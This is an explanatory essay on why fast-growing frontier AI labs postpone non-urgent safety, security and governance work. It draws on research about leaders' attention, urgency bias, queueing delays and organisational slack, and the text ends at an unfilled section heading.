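# Why fast-growing AI labs neglect non-urgent safety and governance work

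## What work do AI labs put off, and what counts as neglect?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. There are only a handful of them, according to *Leading AI companies*, a page by the research group Epoch AI. The labs say that safety research, internal oversight and preparation for future risks matter greatly. But much of this work has no near deadline, and it often slips when a launch, a rival or a funding round needs an immediate decision. Some of this delay is ordinary management, since every company puts things off. Whether a delay counts as neglect depends on the standard used to judge it.

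### What a lab has to divide

The leaders of a lab divide money, staff, their own time and compute among products, capability research and safety work. Compute is the computing power that trains models, runs research and serves customers. Capability research makes models stronger, and safety work makes them less likely to cause harm. The economist Li Gan (2026) writes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that all three uses need the same chips, so a chip used for safety research is not serving customers or advancing capabilities.

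Chips and data centres take so much of the budget that decisions about money and compute are nearly the same. Anthropic's plans run to hundreds of billions of dollars (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Gan calculates from the accounts Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, compared with at most 38 percent in 2025. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users.

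Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute over eight days in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The estimate is uncertain because the period is short and, as Gan notes, it rests on best-effort labels. It also depends on how safety work is defined. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to overcount capability work, since a lab under a limit has a motive to relabel its projects. Under a rule that strict, the 6 percent would probably shrink.

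Safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so its share of compute understates the effort. Anthropic made this point itself, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology report. An internal audit or an emergency plan needs almost no compute. The measure is still useful because outsiders could check it. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

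The evidence on staff is thinner. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026) roughly estimates in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the industry's safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Epoch AI found that sales and related roles rose within a year from 17 to 31 percent of Anthropic's open positions, and from 18 to 28 percent of OpenAI's. These are shares of vacancies, not of employees, and a lab can add salespeople without removing any safety researchers. But each new group of staff brings questions to the same few executives, and outsiders have the least information about how those executives spend their time.

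### Work with a deadline and work without one

Some safety work is urgent, meaning that a set date or a visible harm forces staff to do it promptly. Before a lab launches a new model, staff test it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and the lab doesn't launch until it has their results. When a model misbehaves in use or an intruder gets into the lab's systems, staff have to contain the damage at once. When a regulator sets a deadline for a report or other document, the lab has to deliver it on time or face a penalty.

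Non-urgent safety work is safety, governance or preparedness work that matters but has no near deadline and causes no visible harm if it slips this month. (Preparedness means work ahead of need on dangerous capabilities or emergencies.) Six kinds come up repeatedly:

- Long-range alignment research looks for ways to make models much stronger than today's pursue the goals that their developers intend.
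- Security upgrades for future models protect the lab against thieves who might not bother to steal the present model but would go to great lengths for a later one.
- Safeguards for the next capability threshold are the protections that a lab's own policy requires once a model reaches a stated level of ability, such as giving real help to someone building a weapon.
- Internal audit means that staff who do not answer to the product teams check whether the lab does what its policies require.
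- Emergency plans settle in advance who may shut a model down, whom to call, and how the lab keeps working if someone steals a model or loses control of one.
- Board oversight means that directors with enough time and information question the executives' decisions about risk before those decisions are final.

A lab can set up board oversight and still put off safety work. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed for its share sale, describes a trust of financially disinterested trustees who generally have the power to elect a majority of the board. The founders' shares carry 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. The trust puts directors on the board whom ordinary shareholders did not choose, but this does not guarantee that they will spend any time this quarter on the security of next year's models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the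 trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and adds that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

A task can be important without being urgent, and its urgency can change. A lab urgently needs to run its pre-launch tests, but it can put off designing better ones for the model after next. Work on a safeguard for the next threshold can wait for months, then suddenly become urgent when a model turns out to have crossed that threshold. If the safeguard takes half a year to build, the lab must choose between holding back a finished product and releasing it with weaker protection than planned.

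A lab can also create urgency on purpose. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that labs adopt common limits on model capability and commit not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a particular milestone. Such a rule would give monitoring research a deadline it otherwise lacks, because labs would have to reach the milestone before their next model could cross the limit.

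### Three standards for calling a delay neglect

Under the narrowest standard, a lab neglects a task if it does less than it said it would in its own published plan. Outsiders can apply this standard without guessing at motives if the plan names a task and a date. But a lab can meet it by promising little. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies committed to monitor their models, with independent auditors and a board committee to oversee the results. Gan points out that the accord sets no compute for safety research. A signatory could therefore halve that compute without breaking its commitments under the accord.

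By another standard, a delay is neglect if the lab's leaders would have decided against it had they known the facts, taken time to think, and applied their own stated values. This is the closest to the everyday meaning of "neglect", but it is also the hardest to apply because nobody can directly observe what the leaders would have decided under those conditions.

Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is a good test of how much public evidence can show. On September 12, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Yet *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported an outside evaluator's finding that the lab was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The evaluation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration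 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), has a major limitation because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

The gap between the essay and the pace does not necessarily show neglect by the leaders' own standards. Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, and Mowshowitz concludes from the share-sale filing that Anthropic will not do so alone. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its figures, including compute allocation, to change if labs coordinated. Leaders can sincerely want a slower industry and, on reflection, still choose to run a fast lab while the industry is fast. Their employees seem to see a similar bind. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) recounts that more than 1,000 people at frontier labs signed an open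 letter in the summer of 2026 asking the US government for tools to pace development.

The broadest standard is what society would choose. It includes the hazard externality, which is the part of the risk from a lab's speed that falls on other people and that the lab therefore doesn't count when making decisions. A lab can keep every promise and reflect carefully but still do too little by this standard.

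Gan's model illustrates what a social planner might want. A lab initially puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety and 45 percent into serving customers, which in one scenario leads to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe over 18 months of rapid progress. A regulator then minimises that chance without reducing customers' services over those months by more than 11.5 percent. If the new split stays constant and the extra safety compute comes from customers' share, safety gets about 15 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 58 percent. Using more of the safety compute early lowers it to 51 percent. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead, early use lowers it to 14 percent.

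These numbers follow from assumed hazards, and Gan presents them as a conditional scenario. The lab in the model has no aims of its own, so the model cannot measure how far a real lab falls short. It is more useful for showing why timing matters. Safety knowledge that arrives early protects against all the danger still to come, and two quarters are a third of an 18-month scenario. Gan assumes that safety learning depends on the share of compute and not on the amount. If the amount matters too, the case for going early is weaker, because the lab's compute doubles every six months in the scenario and the same share would soon provide twice as much.

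### One postponement, three verdicts

Suppose a lab plans to move its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, into a better-protected system. In January a product launch needs the same engineers, so the lab puts the upgrade off for two quarters. No one steals the weights during the delay. The figures that follow are invented.

The lab's published policy requires the upgrade before any model reaches the next capability threshold. No model reaches it by July, so the lab has not neglected the upgrade by the policy's standard.

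To the leaders, the upgrade was not worth delaying the launch. Over the two quarters, it would have cut the chance of a theft from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. A theft would cost the lab $4 billion, so that 1.5-point reduction was worth $60 million. Doing the upgrade on time would have delayed the launch at a cost of $100 million. When the leaders compare the two figures with time to reflect, they postpone the upgrade again, so by the standard of their own reflective choice there is still no neglect.

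But a thief could also use the model against other people. Suppose this would cost outsiders a further $20 billion. The upgrade was then worth $360 million to everyone combined. It would have cost the lab $100 million and customers perhaps another $50 million from waiting for the product, so for society as a whole it was worth doing in January.

Small changes to the story change the verdicts. In one version, delaying the launch would have cost the lab only $40 million, and nobody showed the leaders the estimate of theft risk. They would have chosen the upgrade if they had seen the estimate, so postponing the upgrade fails the reflective standard but still fits the lab's plan. In another version, the lab had promised the upgrade by March, but its engineers spent those months containing an ongoing break-in that threatened far greater losses. The lab broke its plan, but both its leaders and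 society would have wanted it to.

| Version of the delay | Less than the published plan? | Less than leaders would choose on reflection? | Less than society would choose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No date in the plan; a late launch costs the lab $100 million | No | No | Yes |
| No date in the plan; a late launch costs $40 million; leaders never saw the risk estimate | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plan promised March; engineers were containing a live break-in | Yes | No | No |

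### Four explanations, and why the difference matters

Three terms recur in explanations of such delays. Attention is leaders' limited capacity to notice issues, think about them and make decisions. A lab's attention structure is the set of meetings, reports, roles, rules and incentives that determines which issues reach its leaders. Slack is money, compute, staff time or leaders' time beyond what current operations need. A structural commitment is a rule, budget, role or legal duty that protects work without requiring busy leaders to decide each time.

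Research on firms and on AI races suggests four reasons why non-urgent safety work slips, and more than one can hold at the same lab:

- Limited attention: urgent matters fill the leaders' agenda, so they never properly consider the work that can wait.
- Missing slack: the leaders consider the work and want it, but have no spare people, chips or hours to give it.
- Self-reinforcing delay: each postponement leaves the lab less able to do the work and under more pressure later, which makes the next postponement more likely.
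- Competition: the leaders judge that a lab which stops to do the work will lose ground to rivals that do not.

The remedy depends on the cause of the neglect. If leaders are short of attention, the lab can change what reaches them, for instance by reserving a fixed place on the agenda or giving an officer the right to interrupt them. If the lab lacks slack, it needs a reserve of staff or compute that product teams cannot take. If delay reinforces itself, timing is especially important, because a modest effort before the lab's skills and systems deteriorate may do more than a large one afterwards.

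Competition is the hard case because a lab's leaders have a lasting reason to drop any commitment that makes it lose its position. The pressure to compete is strong. Mills (2026) reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to sell shares at multi-trillion-dollar valuations, which they must justify with better and better models. A law or an agreement that also binds rivals would weaken the incentive to drop the commitment.

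A remedy that addresses the wrong cause of neglect won't help. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds on hand at $131 billion, so a donation for a security upgrade would probably change nothing, though the lab might still be short of chips or engineers. Likewise, making the upgrade a fixed item on a monthly agenda would help the leaders who never saw the risk estimate, but those who saw it and preferred the $100 million launch would keep postponing the upgrade.

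## How do limits on leaders' attention push non-urgent work aside?

A lab's leaders can decide on a security upgrade without seeing the estimate of theft risk in an employee's spreadsheet. Herbert Simon, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, assumed in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) that people can think about only a few options at once, and only some of the consequences of each. A large organisation has plenty of information, but its leaders' limited attention restricts how much of it they can use in a decision.

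Simon added that organisations direct their leaders' limited attention. Reports, job titles and meetings influence which matters reach an executive, so equally sincere executives at different firms may neglect different things.

### From a leader's focus to the firm's structure

Fifty years later, the management scholar Ocasio (1997) turned Simon's idea into a general, three-step account of how firms behave. *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* argues that decision-makers attend both to issues and to what Ocasio calls answers, the projects, routines and proposals available for dealing with those issues.

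Decision-makers act on the few issues and answers they have in mind, and concentrating on one issue makes them slower to notice and act on others. Well-practised routines are a partial exception because they need less attention. A lab that has tested dozens of models before launch can probably test the next one with little attention from its leaders, but an emergency plan of a kind nobody there has written before needs much more.

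Ocasio next argues that what people focus on depends on their situation. His main evidence is a set of field experiments on littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones. But they littered even less where a single piece of litter lay on the ground, and they also littered less after seeing someone else drop litter in a clean place. If people were simply imitating each other, the opposite would have happened. The likely explanation is that the lone piece of litter reminded people of a norm they already held. The experiments show that behaviour can change because people notice something different, with no change in their values, although littering in a car park is very different from making decisions in a boardroom.

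The last step is that the firm's structure determines which situations its decision-makers are in. Ocasio describes four parts of this structure:

- The rules of the game are the shared and often unspoken ideas about what counts as success. In the 1990s, Bill Gates saw Microsoft's main challenge as being the first company to exploit successive shifts in computer technology, and Ocasio credits this rule with driving the company's effort into internet projects.
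- Players are people with enough influence to shape what others attend to, whether or not they are in the room. A chief executive can sway a board committee without being a member of it.
- Structural positions are roles, which give people responsibility for some problems and permission to ignore others.
- Resources are the staff, money, equipment and technology that the firm can use, and they make some answers much easier to choose than others.

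In *Attention to Attention* (2011), Ocasio drew on neuroscience to distinguish top-down attention, which follows people's goals and existing understanding, from stimulus-driven attention, which responds to sudden or conspicuous events. Leaders need both, since ignoring alarms would be dangerous. But an unfinished plan doesn't set off alarms the way an outage does, so non-urgent safety work depends almost entirely on top-down attention, which each alarm interrupts.

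### An emergency plan on its way to a decision

Suppose a hypothetical lab has a half-finished plan for what to do if someone steals a model. The draft specifies which engineer to wake, but not who may shut the model down for paying customers or who calls the government. Everyone who has read the draft wants the lab to finish it.

The engineer on call knows about the gap, but no alarm has sounded and no customer has complained. If the engineer doesn't mention it, nothing happens. If the engineer files it in the tracking system as "finish incident document", it becomes one of many documentation chores. A manager might have treated it as a weakness in the lab's safeguards if the engineer had written "nobody has authority to shut the model down on a Sunday".

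The security manager sends the leadership a weekly report, with a template that covers incidents, problems that could delay a launch, and missed deadlines. The plan has no deadline, so it never appears as a missed one. If the manager includes it anyway, it becomes the ninth item on the agenda of a one-hour monthly meeting, and a launch takes up fifty minutes. According to Ocasio, a meeting's length and agenda affect which issues get time. The location matters too, because managers who meet at a factory are more likely to think about production.

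The next month, the plan is second on the agenda, but the general counsel is away with investors. Without a lawyer present, the others don't want to decide about calling the government, so they wait. A month later everyone is present, and the head of product asks what the work would delay. They have a forecast of how many users the launch will bring but no comparable figure for the plan. Promotions at this lab also tend to go to people who ship products.

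Even if the leaders agree that the plan matters, they need someone to write it. The product teams have project managers but the plan has none, and Ocasio expects firms to favour answers that their existing resources and routines already contain. If the leaders approve the plan and name an owner, the approval is only what Ocasio calls an organisational move, and carrying it out takes many more decisions. Engineers have to build the shutdown control and someone has to arrange weekend cover, and both tasks compete for attention in other meetings.

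Even though nobody opposes the plan, it can fail at any of eight points. The engineer has to notice the problem and name it, the manager has to report it, it has to get on the agenda, the right people have to attend, they have to see its value, someone has to take ownership, and someone has to follow up. If the plan had an independent 80 percent chance of getting past each point, a figure invented for illustration, it would get past all eight about 17 percent of the time. If staff started again every month, they would need about six attempts on average, or half a year. A series of small, forgivable failures can therefore cause a long delay.

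### Goals that take turns

A lab's leaders may also have two conflicting goals and never compare them directly. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March rejected the idea that a firm has a single consistent set of goals. Sales staff want to please every customer, for example, while factory managers want steady production. Firms rarely decide which goal matters more, and instead attend to one for a while and then the other. Cyert and March called this sequential attention to goals. Slack makes it easier by letting a firm do tolerably well on both.

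This helps explain how leaders can sincerely promise safety one month and rush a launch the next. In Cyert and March's account, managers start searching for solutions when performance on a goal falls below a level they find acceptable. Non-urgent safety work can slip without visible harm, so managers are likely to attend to it only after something has gone wrong.

Leaders' attention to safety after an incident may also be brief. Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler argue in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015) that a serious error draws a firm's attention to safety, but that this attention fades as other goals return. If labs behave the same way, staff might finish an emergency plan in the months after an incident, but alignment research that takes three years would need leaders' support long after most of them had stopped thinking about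 the incident.

Putting safety people in charge of an agenda doesn't remove the bottleneck either. Bilian Ni Sullivan's *Competition and Beyond* (2010) examines rulemaking by the US aviation regulator as a process in which problems compete for the attention of the people who write the rules. A regulator has no product to launch, but its staff still cannot write every safety rule at once. A lab's safety team has a similar problem. Pre-launch tests and live incidents are safety work too, and they can push aside an internal audit as easily as a sales meeting can. (Whether this leads to more accidents is a separate matter, and other industries have better data on it.)

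### What research on firms supports

The broad claim that leaders' attention affects what firms do has reasonable support. *The attention-based view* (Brielmaier and Friesl, 2022) reviewed 173 articles from well-ranked management journals. One study found that differences in how much chief executives attended to the future and to the world outside the firm helped explain differences in innovation. Another, of Chinese firms, found that innovative results were linked to top managers' attention to innovation. Across this research, innovation seems to need a minimum of attention from decision-makers and to suffer when unrelated issues distract them.

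Innovation is a useful comparison because, like safety work, it often has no near deadline. It is an easier case than safety, though, since a successful new product eventually earns the firm money and leaders notice it, while preventing a theft earns nothing and gives leaders no event to notice.

The evidence is much weaker on what happens inside a particular meeting. Brielmaier and Friesl conclude that researchers have studied attention structures closely but know little about the situations in which people turn from one issue to another. In their framework, "crowding" is a feature of those situations, so the idea most relevant to the emergency plan is in the least-studied part of the theory. Each step in the plan's path is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for the sequence.

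They also warn that firm-level studies do not rule out other explanations. For example, several found that more diverse top management teams allocate attention differently and that their firms then perform differently. But a general change in the firm's direction could have caused both the new team and the new results.

The theory's own supporters accept some of these limits. In *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm*, Joseph, Laureiro-Martinez and colleagues (2024), including Ocasio, list as established that top managers' attention affects how firms adapt and innovate in technology, and that formal structures and communication channels shape the strategic agenda. They think that ideas about how attention shifts among goals over time still need more support in theory and data. Those ideas include much of what Cyert and March's claim would need to predict a lab's behaviour.

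One study they describe comes fairly close to the problem of work that can wait. Mack and colleagues examined US banks from 2002 to 2010, which includes the mortgage crisis. Banks whose top managers were strongly focused and consistent over time were more likely to break with the status quo and reduce their exposure to property loans, as the attention-based view predicts. However, well-run banks might have had both steadier managers and better judgement about loans, so the result doesn't show that attention alone made the difference.

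Boynton studied managers' attention to the long term, using transcripts of public companies' quarterly investor calls from 2003 to 2017. Among firms with broad technological knowledge, those whose managers talked more about the long term were more likely to turn that knowledge into growth. This measure is rough because managers choose their words on these calls to please investors. An AI lab's leaders could likewise talk publicly about the next decade while spending all their time on the next launch.

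Some researchers think it is too simple to treat leaders' attention as a bottleneck. Kudesia and Lang, drawing on 80 case studies of 42 crises, emphasise the quality of attention, meaning whether people stay with an issue, understand it in detail, and agree about it with their colleagues. On this view, a lab could gain more by keeping the same few leaders on one problem for a month than by adding another hour of meetings on ten problems.

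Reorganisations can also disrupt the channels that carry issues to leaders. Plotnikova and colleagues studied the telecoms company Ericsson before and after a large restructuring, and found staff reviving some of the communication channels it had disrupted. In a lab that reorganises every few months, the person who used to take security worries straight to the chief executive may now report to someone else, and the staff who relied on that route may take a while to build another.

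### Do people choose urgent tasks that pay less?

Even when an unfinished plan reaches the right people at the right time, some of them choose a more urgent task instead. People often have good reasons for doing urgent tasks first. The urgent task may be easier, its reward may come sooner or be more certain, or they may plan to do the important one afterwards. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, Yang and Hsee, 2018) controlled for these reasons in five experiments to test whether a short deadline has an appeal of its own.

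The first experiment involved 124 people, according to the Press Herald, a newspaper in Maine. They chose between writing one product review for three chocolates and another for five. When the only difference was the reward, almost everyone chose five. Another group was told they had 10 minutes to finish the three-chocolate task and 24 hours to finish the five-chocolate task. Most still chose the larger reward, but 31 percent chose the smaller one. Without the difference in deadlines, 13.3 percent did, according to *Mere Urgency Effect* in Why We Buy, a marketing newsletter and a weaker source. If that figure is right, the deadline changed the choice of roughly one person in six.

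The urgency was an illusion because participants knew the task would take only three minutes and could easily meet the 10-minute deadline, according to Government Executive's *'Urgency Bias' Is Killing Your Productivity* (2018). The participants were college students and paid online workers. One later experiment offered them a $20 gift card for the urgent task and a $25 card for the non-urgent one, and another offered 12 cents for the urgent task and 16 cents for the non-urgent one. Many people again chose the urgent task.

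Ercolano (2018), in *People tend to choose impractical and ineffective approaches to tasks and deadlines*, reported for Johns Hopkins University that the effect was stronger in people who generally felt busy and shrank when the researchers reminded people of the payoffs at the moment of choice. This is relevant to labs because the people who feel busiest may be the most likely to chase a meaningless deadline, and reminding people of the payoffs seems to help.

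Zhu and other colleagues also studied the opposite situation, a distant deadline. In three experiments, people judged a task to be harder when its deadline was further away, and committed more time and money to it. Ercolano notes that this can lead people to put a task off or give up on it. The effect weakened when the task was well defined or when people had done similar work before. An emergency plan for a stolen model has a distant deadline, if it has one at all. Its content is also poorly defined, and few people have written one.

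*Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance* (Wu, 2024), a later master's thesis at the University of Waterloo in Canada, found the opposite tendency in a more complex game. In each of nine rounds, online participants saw six tasks with different deadlines and point values. Each task took five of the 30 available turns, and the deadlines always made it impossible to finish all six. Participants earned a bonus of up to one dollar, depending on their score in a randomly chosen round.

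Some participants arranged all their tasks in advance and could change the order before submitting it. The others picked one task at a time and couldn't go back. Planners earned a median of 90 percent of the best possible score, compared with 81 percent for the others. In Wu's computer simulations, a player who always took the most valuable remaining task and ignored deadlines averaged 82 percent, so the people who chose as they went did about as well as this crude rule.

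The benefit of planning may be smaller than it looks. Wu removed participants who scored below chance in at least seven rounds, including 57 planners and 24 others. If the groups started at equal size, that was more than a third of the planners and 15 percent of the rest. The planning version of the game was harder to submit correctly, and some frustrated players may have thrown tasks out just to finish a round. Removing so many low scorers probably made the planning group's results look better. The planners could also revise their lists, so some of their advantage may have come from trial and error.

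The mere urgency effect did not replicate, as people in both groups gave too much weight to importance and too little to urgency. Wu suggests that the original rewards differed too little to engage people, and that a game with many tasks reduces the pressure of any one deadline. Unlike the original experiments, the game also had real deadlines, so a player who ignored them lost points.

The results may also be compatible if people neglect important work mainly when they cannot see what it is worth. Wu showed participants every task's value next to its deadline and told them to earn as many points as possible, which resembles the reminder that weakened the effect in Zhu's research. If so, the lab's emergency plan is at a disadvantage because, unlike the launch, it has no number attached to it, even when the lab's leaders would choose well in Wu's game.

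Interrupting tasks lowered people's scores in Wu's second experiment. This time, all the participants chose tasks as they went, and some could leave a task half done to start another. Those who could switch earned 72 percent of the best score on average, compared with 80 percent for those who had to finish each task they started. Among the people who could switch, those who switched more often tended to earn less.

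### How far this carries to executives

Executives should be less prone to the mere urgency effect than these participants, none of whom was running a company. Executives face the same kinds of choice every week, have staff to remind them what matters, and can delegate. The participants also stood to gain only a few chocolates or a few dollars, and a decision worth $100 million gets more thought than one worth four cents.

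Other differences suggest the effect could be stronger among lab leaders. Executives are busy, and the effect was stronger in busy people. The payoff from safety work is also uncertain and hard to see, whereas the experimenters named an exact reward for each task. There is no good way to work out the net effect of all these differences, so I would not take 31 percent, or any other figure from these experiments, as an estimate for the leaders of a lab.

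A larger field experiment with real savings offers some support for the general mechanism. *Save More Today or Tomorrow* (Reiff, Dai and colleagues, 2023) found that offering 5,196 people the choice of saving more now or later lowered their saving, apparently because they took the offer of "later" as a sign that acting wasn't urgent. Non-urgent safety work nearly always comes with the option of doing it later. A security chief who accurately tells the board that an upgrade can wait until spring may still make the upgrade less likely.

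Leaders can also make requests seem urgent to their staff without meaning to. Giurge, a researcher at London Business School, documented an "email urgency bias" in eight preregistered experiments with 4,004 people. Those who received non-urgent work emails outside normal hours overestimated how quickly the sender expected a reply. An executive's question on a Sunday could therefore take an engineer away from work on an emergency plan, even though the executive would have been happy to wait until Tuesday for an answer.

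The mere urgency effect therefore plausibly contributes to neglect, but I doubt it is the main cause, because most people in the chocolate experiment resisted a fake deadline. A larger influence is probably the structure that gives launches a date, a forecast and a place on the agenda, all of which the plan lacks.

### A long wait without any bias

Non-urgent work can wait for months even if leaders judge every task correctly. A simple example from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows why. In this example, an executive handles one task at a time, always setting aside a non-urgent task when an urgent one arrives and later resuming it where it stopped. Tasks arrive at random, and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, so many are short and a few are very long.

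Let s be the mean length of a task, u the share of the executive's time that urgent tasks take, and n the share that non-urgent tasks take. The mean time from the arrival of a non-urgent task to its completion is:

s / ((1 − u)(1 − u − n))

The factor 1 − u is the share of the executive's time left after urgent work. If urgent tasks take 90 percent of the executive's time, a non-urgent task that needs one day of work takes ten days to finish once the executive starts it. The factor 1 − u − n is the share left after all work. As this share shrinks, the queue of tasks waiting to start gets longer.

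The table below shows the averages for a mean task length of one day and a non-urgent load of 5 percent. The last column shows what would happen if the executive took every task in order of arrival.

| Urgent load | Urgent task finished in | Non-urgent task finished in | Any task, in order of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 days | about 4 days | about 2 days |
| 80% | 5 days | about 33 days | about 7 days |
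| 90% | 10 days | 200 days | 20 days |

When urgent work grows by one-eighth, from 80 to 90 percent of the executive's time, a non-urgent task takes six times as long to finish. At 90 percent, the task takes 200 days, and about 190 of those pass before the executive starts it. At 95 percent, the backlog keeps growing, so there is no stable average.

Always putting urgent work first may still be a sensible rule. At a 90 percent load, it cuts the time for each urgent task from 20 days to 10, and there are eighteen urgent tasks for every non-urgent one. An outage that lasts an extra ten days could easily do more harm than a plan that arrives six months late. But a lab that follows the rule without exception goes most of a working year without its emergency plan.

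This is an illustration, not a forecast, because outsiders don't know how much urgent work any lab's executives have. Real executives delegate, turn down meetings, and sometimes treat an old task as urgent because it has waited so long, which would shorten the delay. Bursts of urgent work around a launch and time lost switching between tasks would lengthen it.

The example suggests why leaders of a fast-growing lab might miss the problem. Growth brings more products, staff and customers, and many of the resulting urgent decisions go to the same few people. As their load rises from 80 to 90 percent, urgent tasks take ten days instead of five. Leaders would notice the delay and might reasonably blame a busy season. Meanwhile, the average wait for the emergency plan would grow from about a month to most of a year.

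## Does spare capacity lead firms to invest for the long term, and do AI labs have any?

If urgent work leaves a lab's leaders no time for an emergency plan, one remedy is to give the lab more managers, engineers and chips than its current work requires. Researchers disagree about what firms do with such spare capacity. Frontier labs also seem unlikely to lack it. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

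### Two views of slack

Cyert and March saw slack as excess resources that help a firm adjust to surprises. A firm that loses a big customer can draw on them for a while instead of cancelling a five-year project. In *On the Measurement of Organizational Slack* (1981), L. J. Bourgeois described slack as a cushion that also lets firms take opportunities. A manager with money to spare can start experiments that will probably fail, a few of which turn out to matter.

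Agency theory, which studies conflicts between a firm's owners and the managers they hire, is less favorable to spare capacity. It predicts that managers with spare money will grow the firm for their own benefit, expand into businesses they don't understand, or work less hard. On this view, owners should limit spare capacity.

Some non-urgent safety work, such as a security upgrade that mostly protects outsiders, earns shareholders little, so a strict agency theorist might object to it as they would to a corporate jet. Anthropic's directors would have a legal answer. The company is a public benefit corporation, and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. However, the law doesn't specify how much the directors should spend on such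 work.

Researchers usually divide slack by how easily a firm can use it:

- Available slack is what a firm can use at once, such as cash in the bank or a chip with nothing to run. One common measure is current assets divided by current liabilities, which compares what the firm can soon turn into cash with what it must soon pay.
- Recoverable slack sits inside everyday costs, and a firm can free it with some effort. Examples are a sales force larger than the firm needs, or two research teams running the same experiment. Researchers often measure it as selling, general and administrative costs divided by sales.
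- Potential slack is what a firm could raise from outside by borrowing or selling shares. A common measure is long-term debt divided by shareholders' equity, where a low ratio suggests more room to borrow.

All of these measures count money. A lab could score well on each of them while every chip and every security engineer was busy.

### What firms do with spare money

Firms with more slack tend to do better financially. *Slack Resources and Firm Performance* (Daniel, Lohrke and colleagues, 2004) combined 80 samples from 66 studies and found this for all three types of slack. However, good performance also creates slack, since profitable firms build up cash. If slack were the cause, earlier slack might predict performance better than the current year's slack does. Daniel and colleagues expected this pattern but didn't find it for recoverable or potential slack. Their results also don't show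 whether slack leads firms to invest for the long term, because they measured financial performance, and a firm can improve this year's profit by cutting long-term work.

Research on innovation comes closer to the question. In *Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?* (1996), Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati argued that innovation rises with slack, or spare capacity, up to a point and then falls. With too little slack, managers won't try anything uncertain and have no attention left for it. With too much, they become lax about which projects to start and fail to stop the bad ones.

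The standard way to test for such a curve is to fit an equation of this form:

innovation = a + b × slack + c × slack²

If b is positive and c is negative, the curve rises and then falls, with its peak where slack equals −b / 2c. But the peak may be at a higher level of slack than any firm in the data has. Suppose b is 6 and c is −0.5, so the peak is at a slack of 6, but no firm in the sample has more than 3. The data then show that each extra unit of slack helps less than the one before, but they contain no evidence that too much slack does harm.

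This problem seems to be common. Argilés-Bosch, Garcia-Blandón and colleagues point out in *An empirical analysis of the curvilinear relationship between slack and firm performance* that many studies report an inverted U after checking only that c is statistically significant. In their data on US firms, most of the relationships curved, but the turning points lay mainly outside the range of the data. They studied profits and sales growth, so their results don't refute Nohria and Gulati's claim about innovation. But this literature isn't a reliable guide to how much slack is too much for a lab.

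Argilés-Bosch and colleagues also describe an argument for the opposite curve, in which a little extra slack achieves nothing. When a firm is very short of resources, urgent tasks absorb whatever it adds, and managers start planning only once they have a good deal to spare. If this is right, one extra engineer on a lab's security team may spend the year answering alarms, while five might finish the upgrade. The researchers offer this as a plausible explanation but do not test it directly.

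### Slack in markets that change quickly

*Buffer or Enabler?* (2025) examined 578 publicly traded US computer-services and software firms from 1998 to 2019, using 3,718 yearly observations. It compared each firm with itself over time so that lasting differences between firms would not affect the results. It measured slack as cash and short-term securities divided by current liabilities, and long-term investment as research and development spending divided by sales.

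A one-unit rise in a firm's slack ratio, meaning extra cash equal to its short-term liabilities, was associated with a rise of 0.049 in its R&D ratio, or about 5 percentage points more of its sales spent on R&D. The relationship was weaker where industry sales were volatile, with an estimated effect of 0.022, which is only weakly significant, compared with 0.104 in stable markets.

The paper probably overstates the contrast between stable and volatile markets. It defines a stable market as one with volatility one standard deviation below average, but its stable-market figure of 0.104 matches what its equation gives for a market with no volatility. Under that definition, the equation gives about 0.07, so the effect in volatile markets is roughly a third as large as in stable ones, not a fifth.

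The effect was also somewhat weaker in fast-growing industries, perhaps because firms there can easily raise outside money. A frontier lab's market is fast-growing and hard to predict, so these results suggest that extra cash would do less for long-term work there than in a slower-growing, more predictable market. The study also has some common weaknesses. A firm may raise cash because it already plans more R&D, and the ratio of R&D to sales rises when sales fall, even if the firm spends no more on R&D.

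### Pressure from analysts

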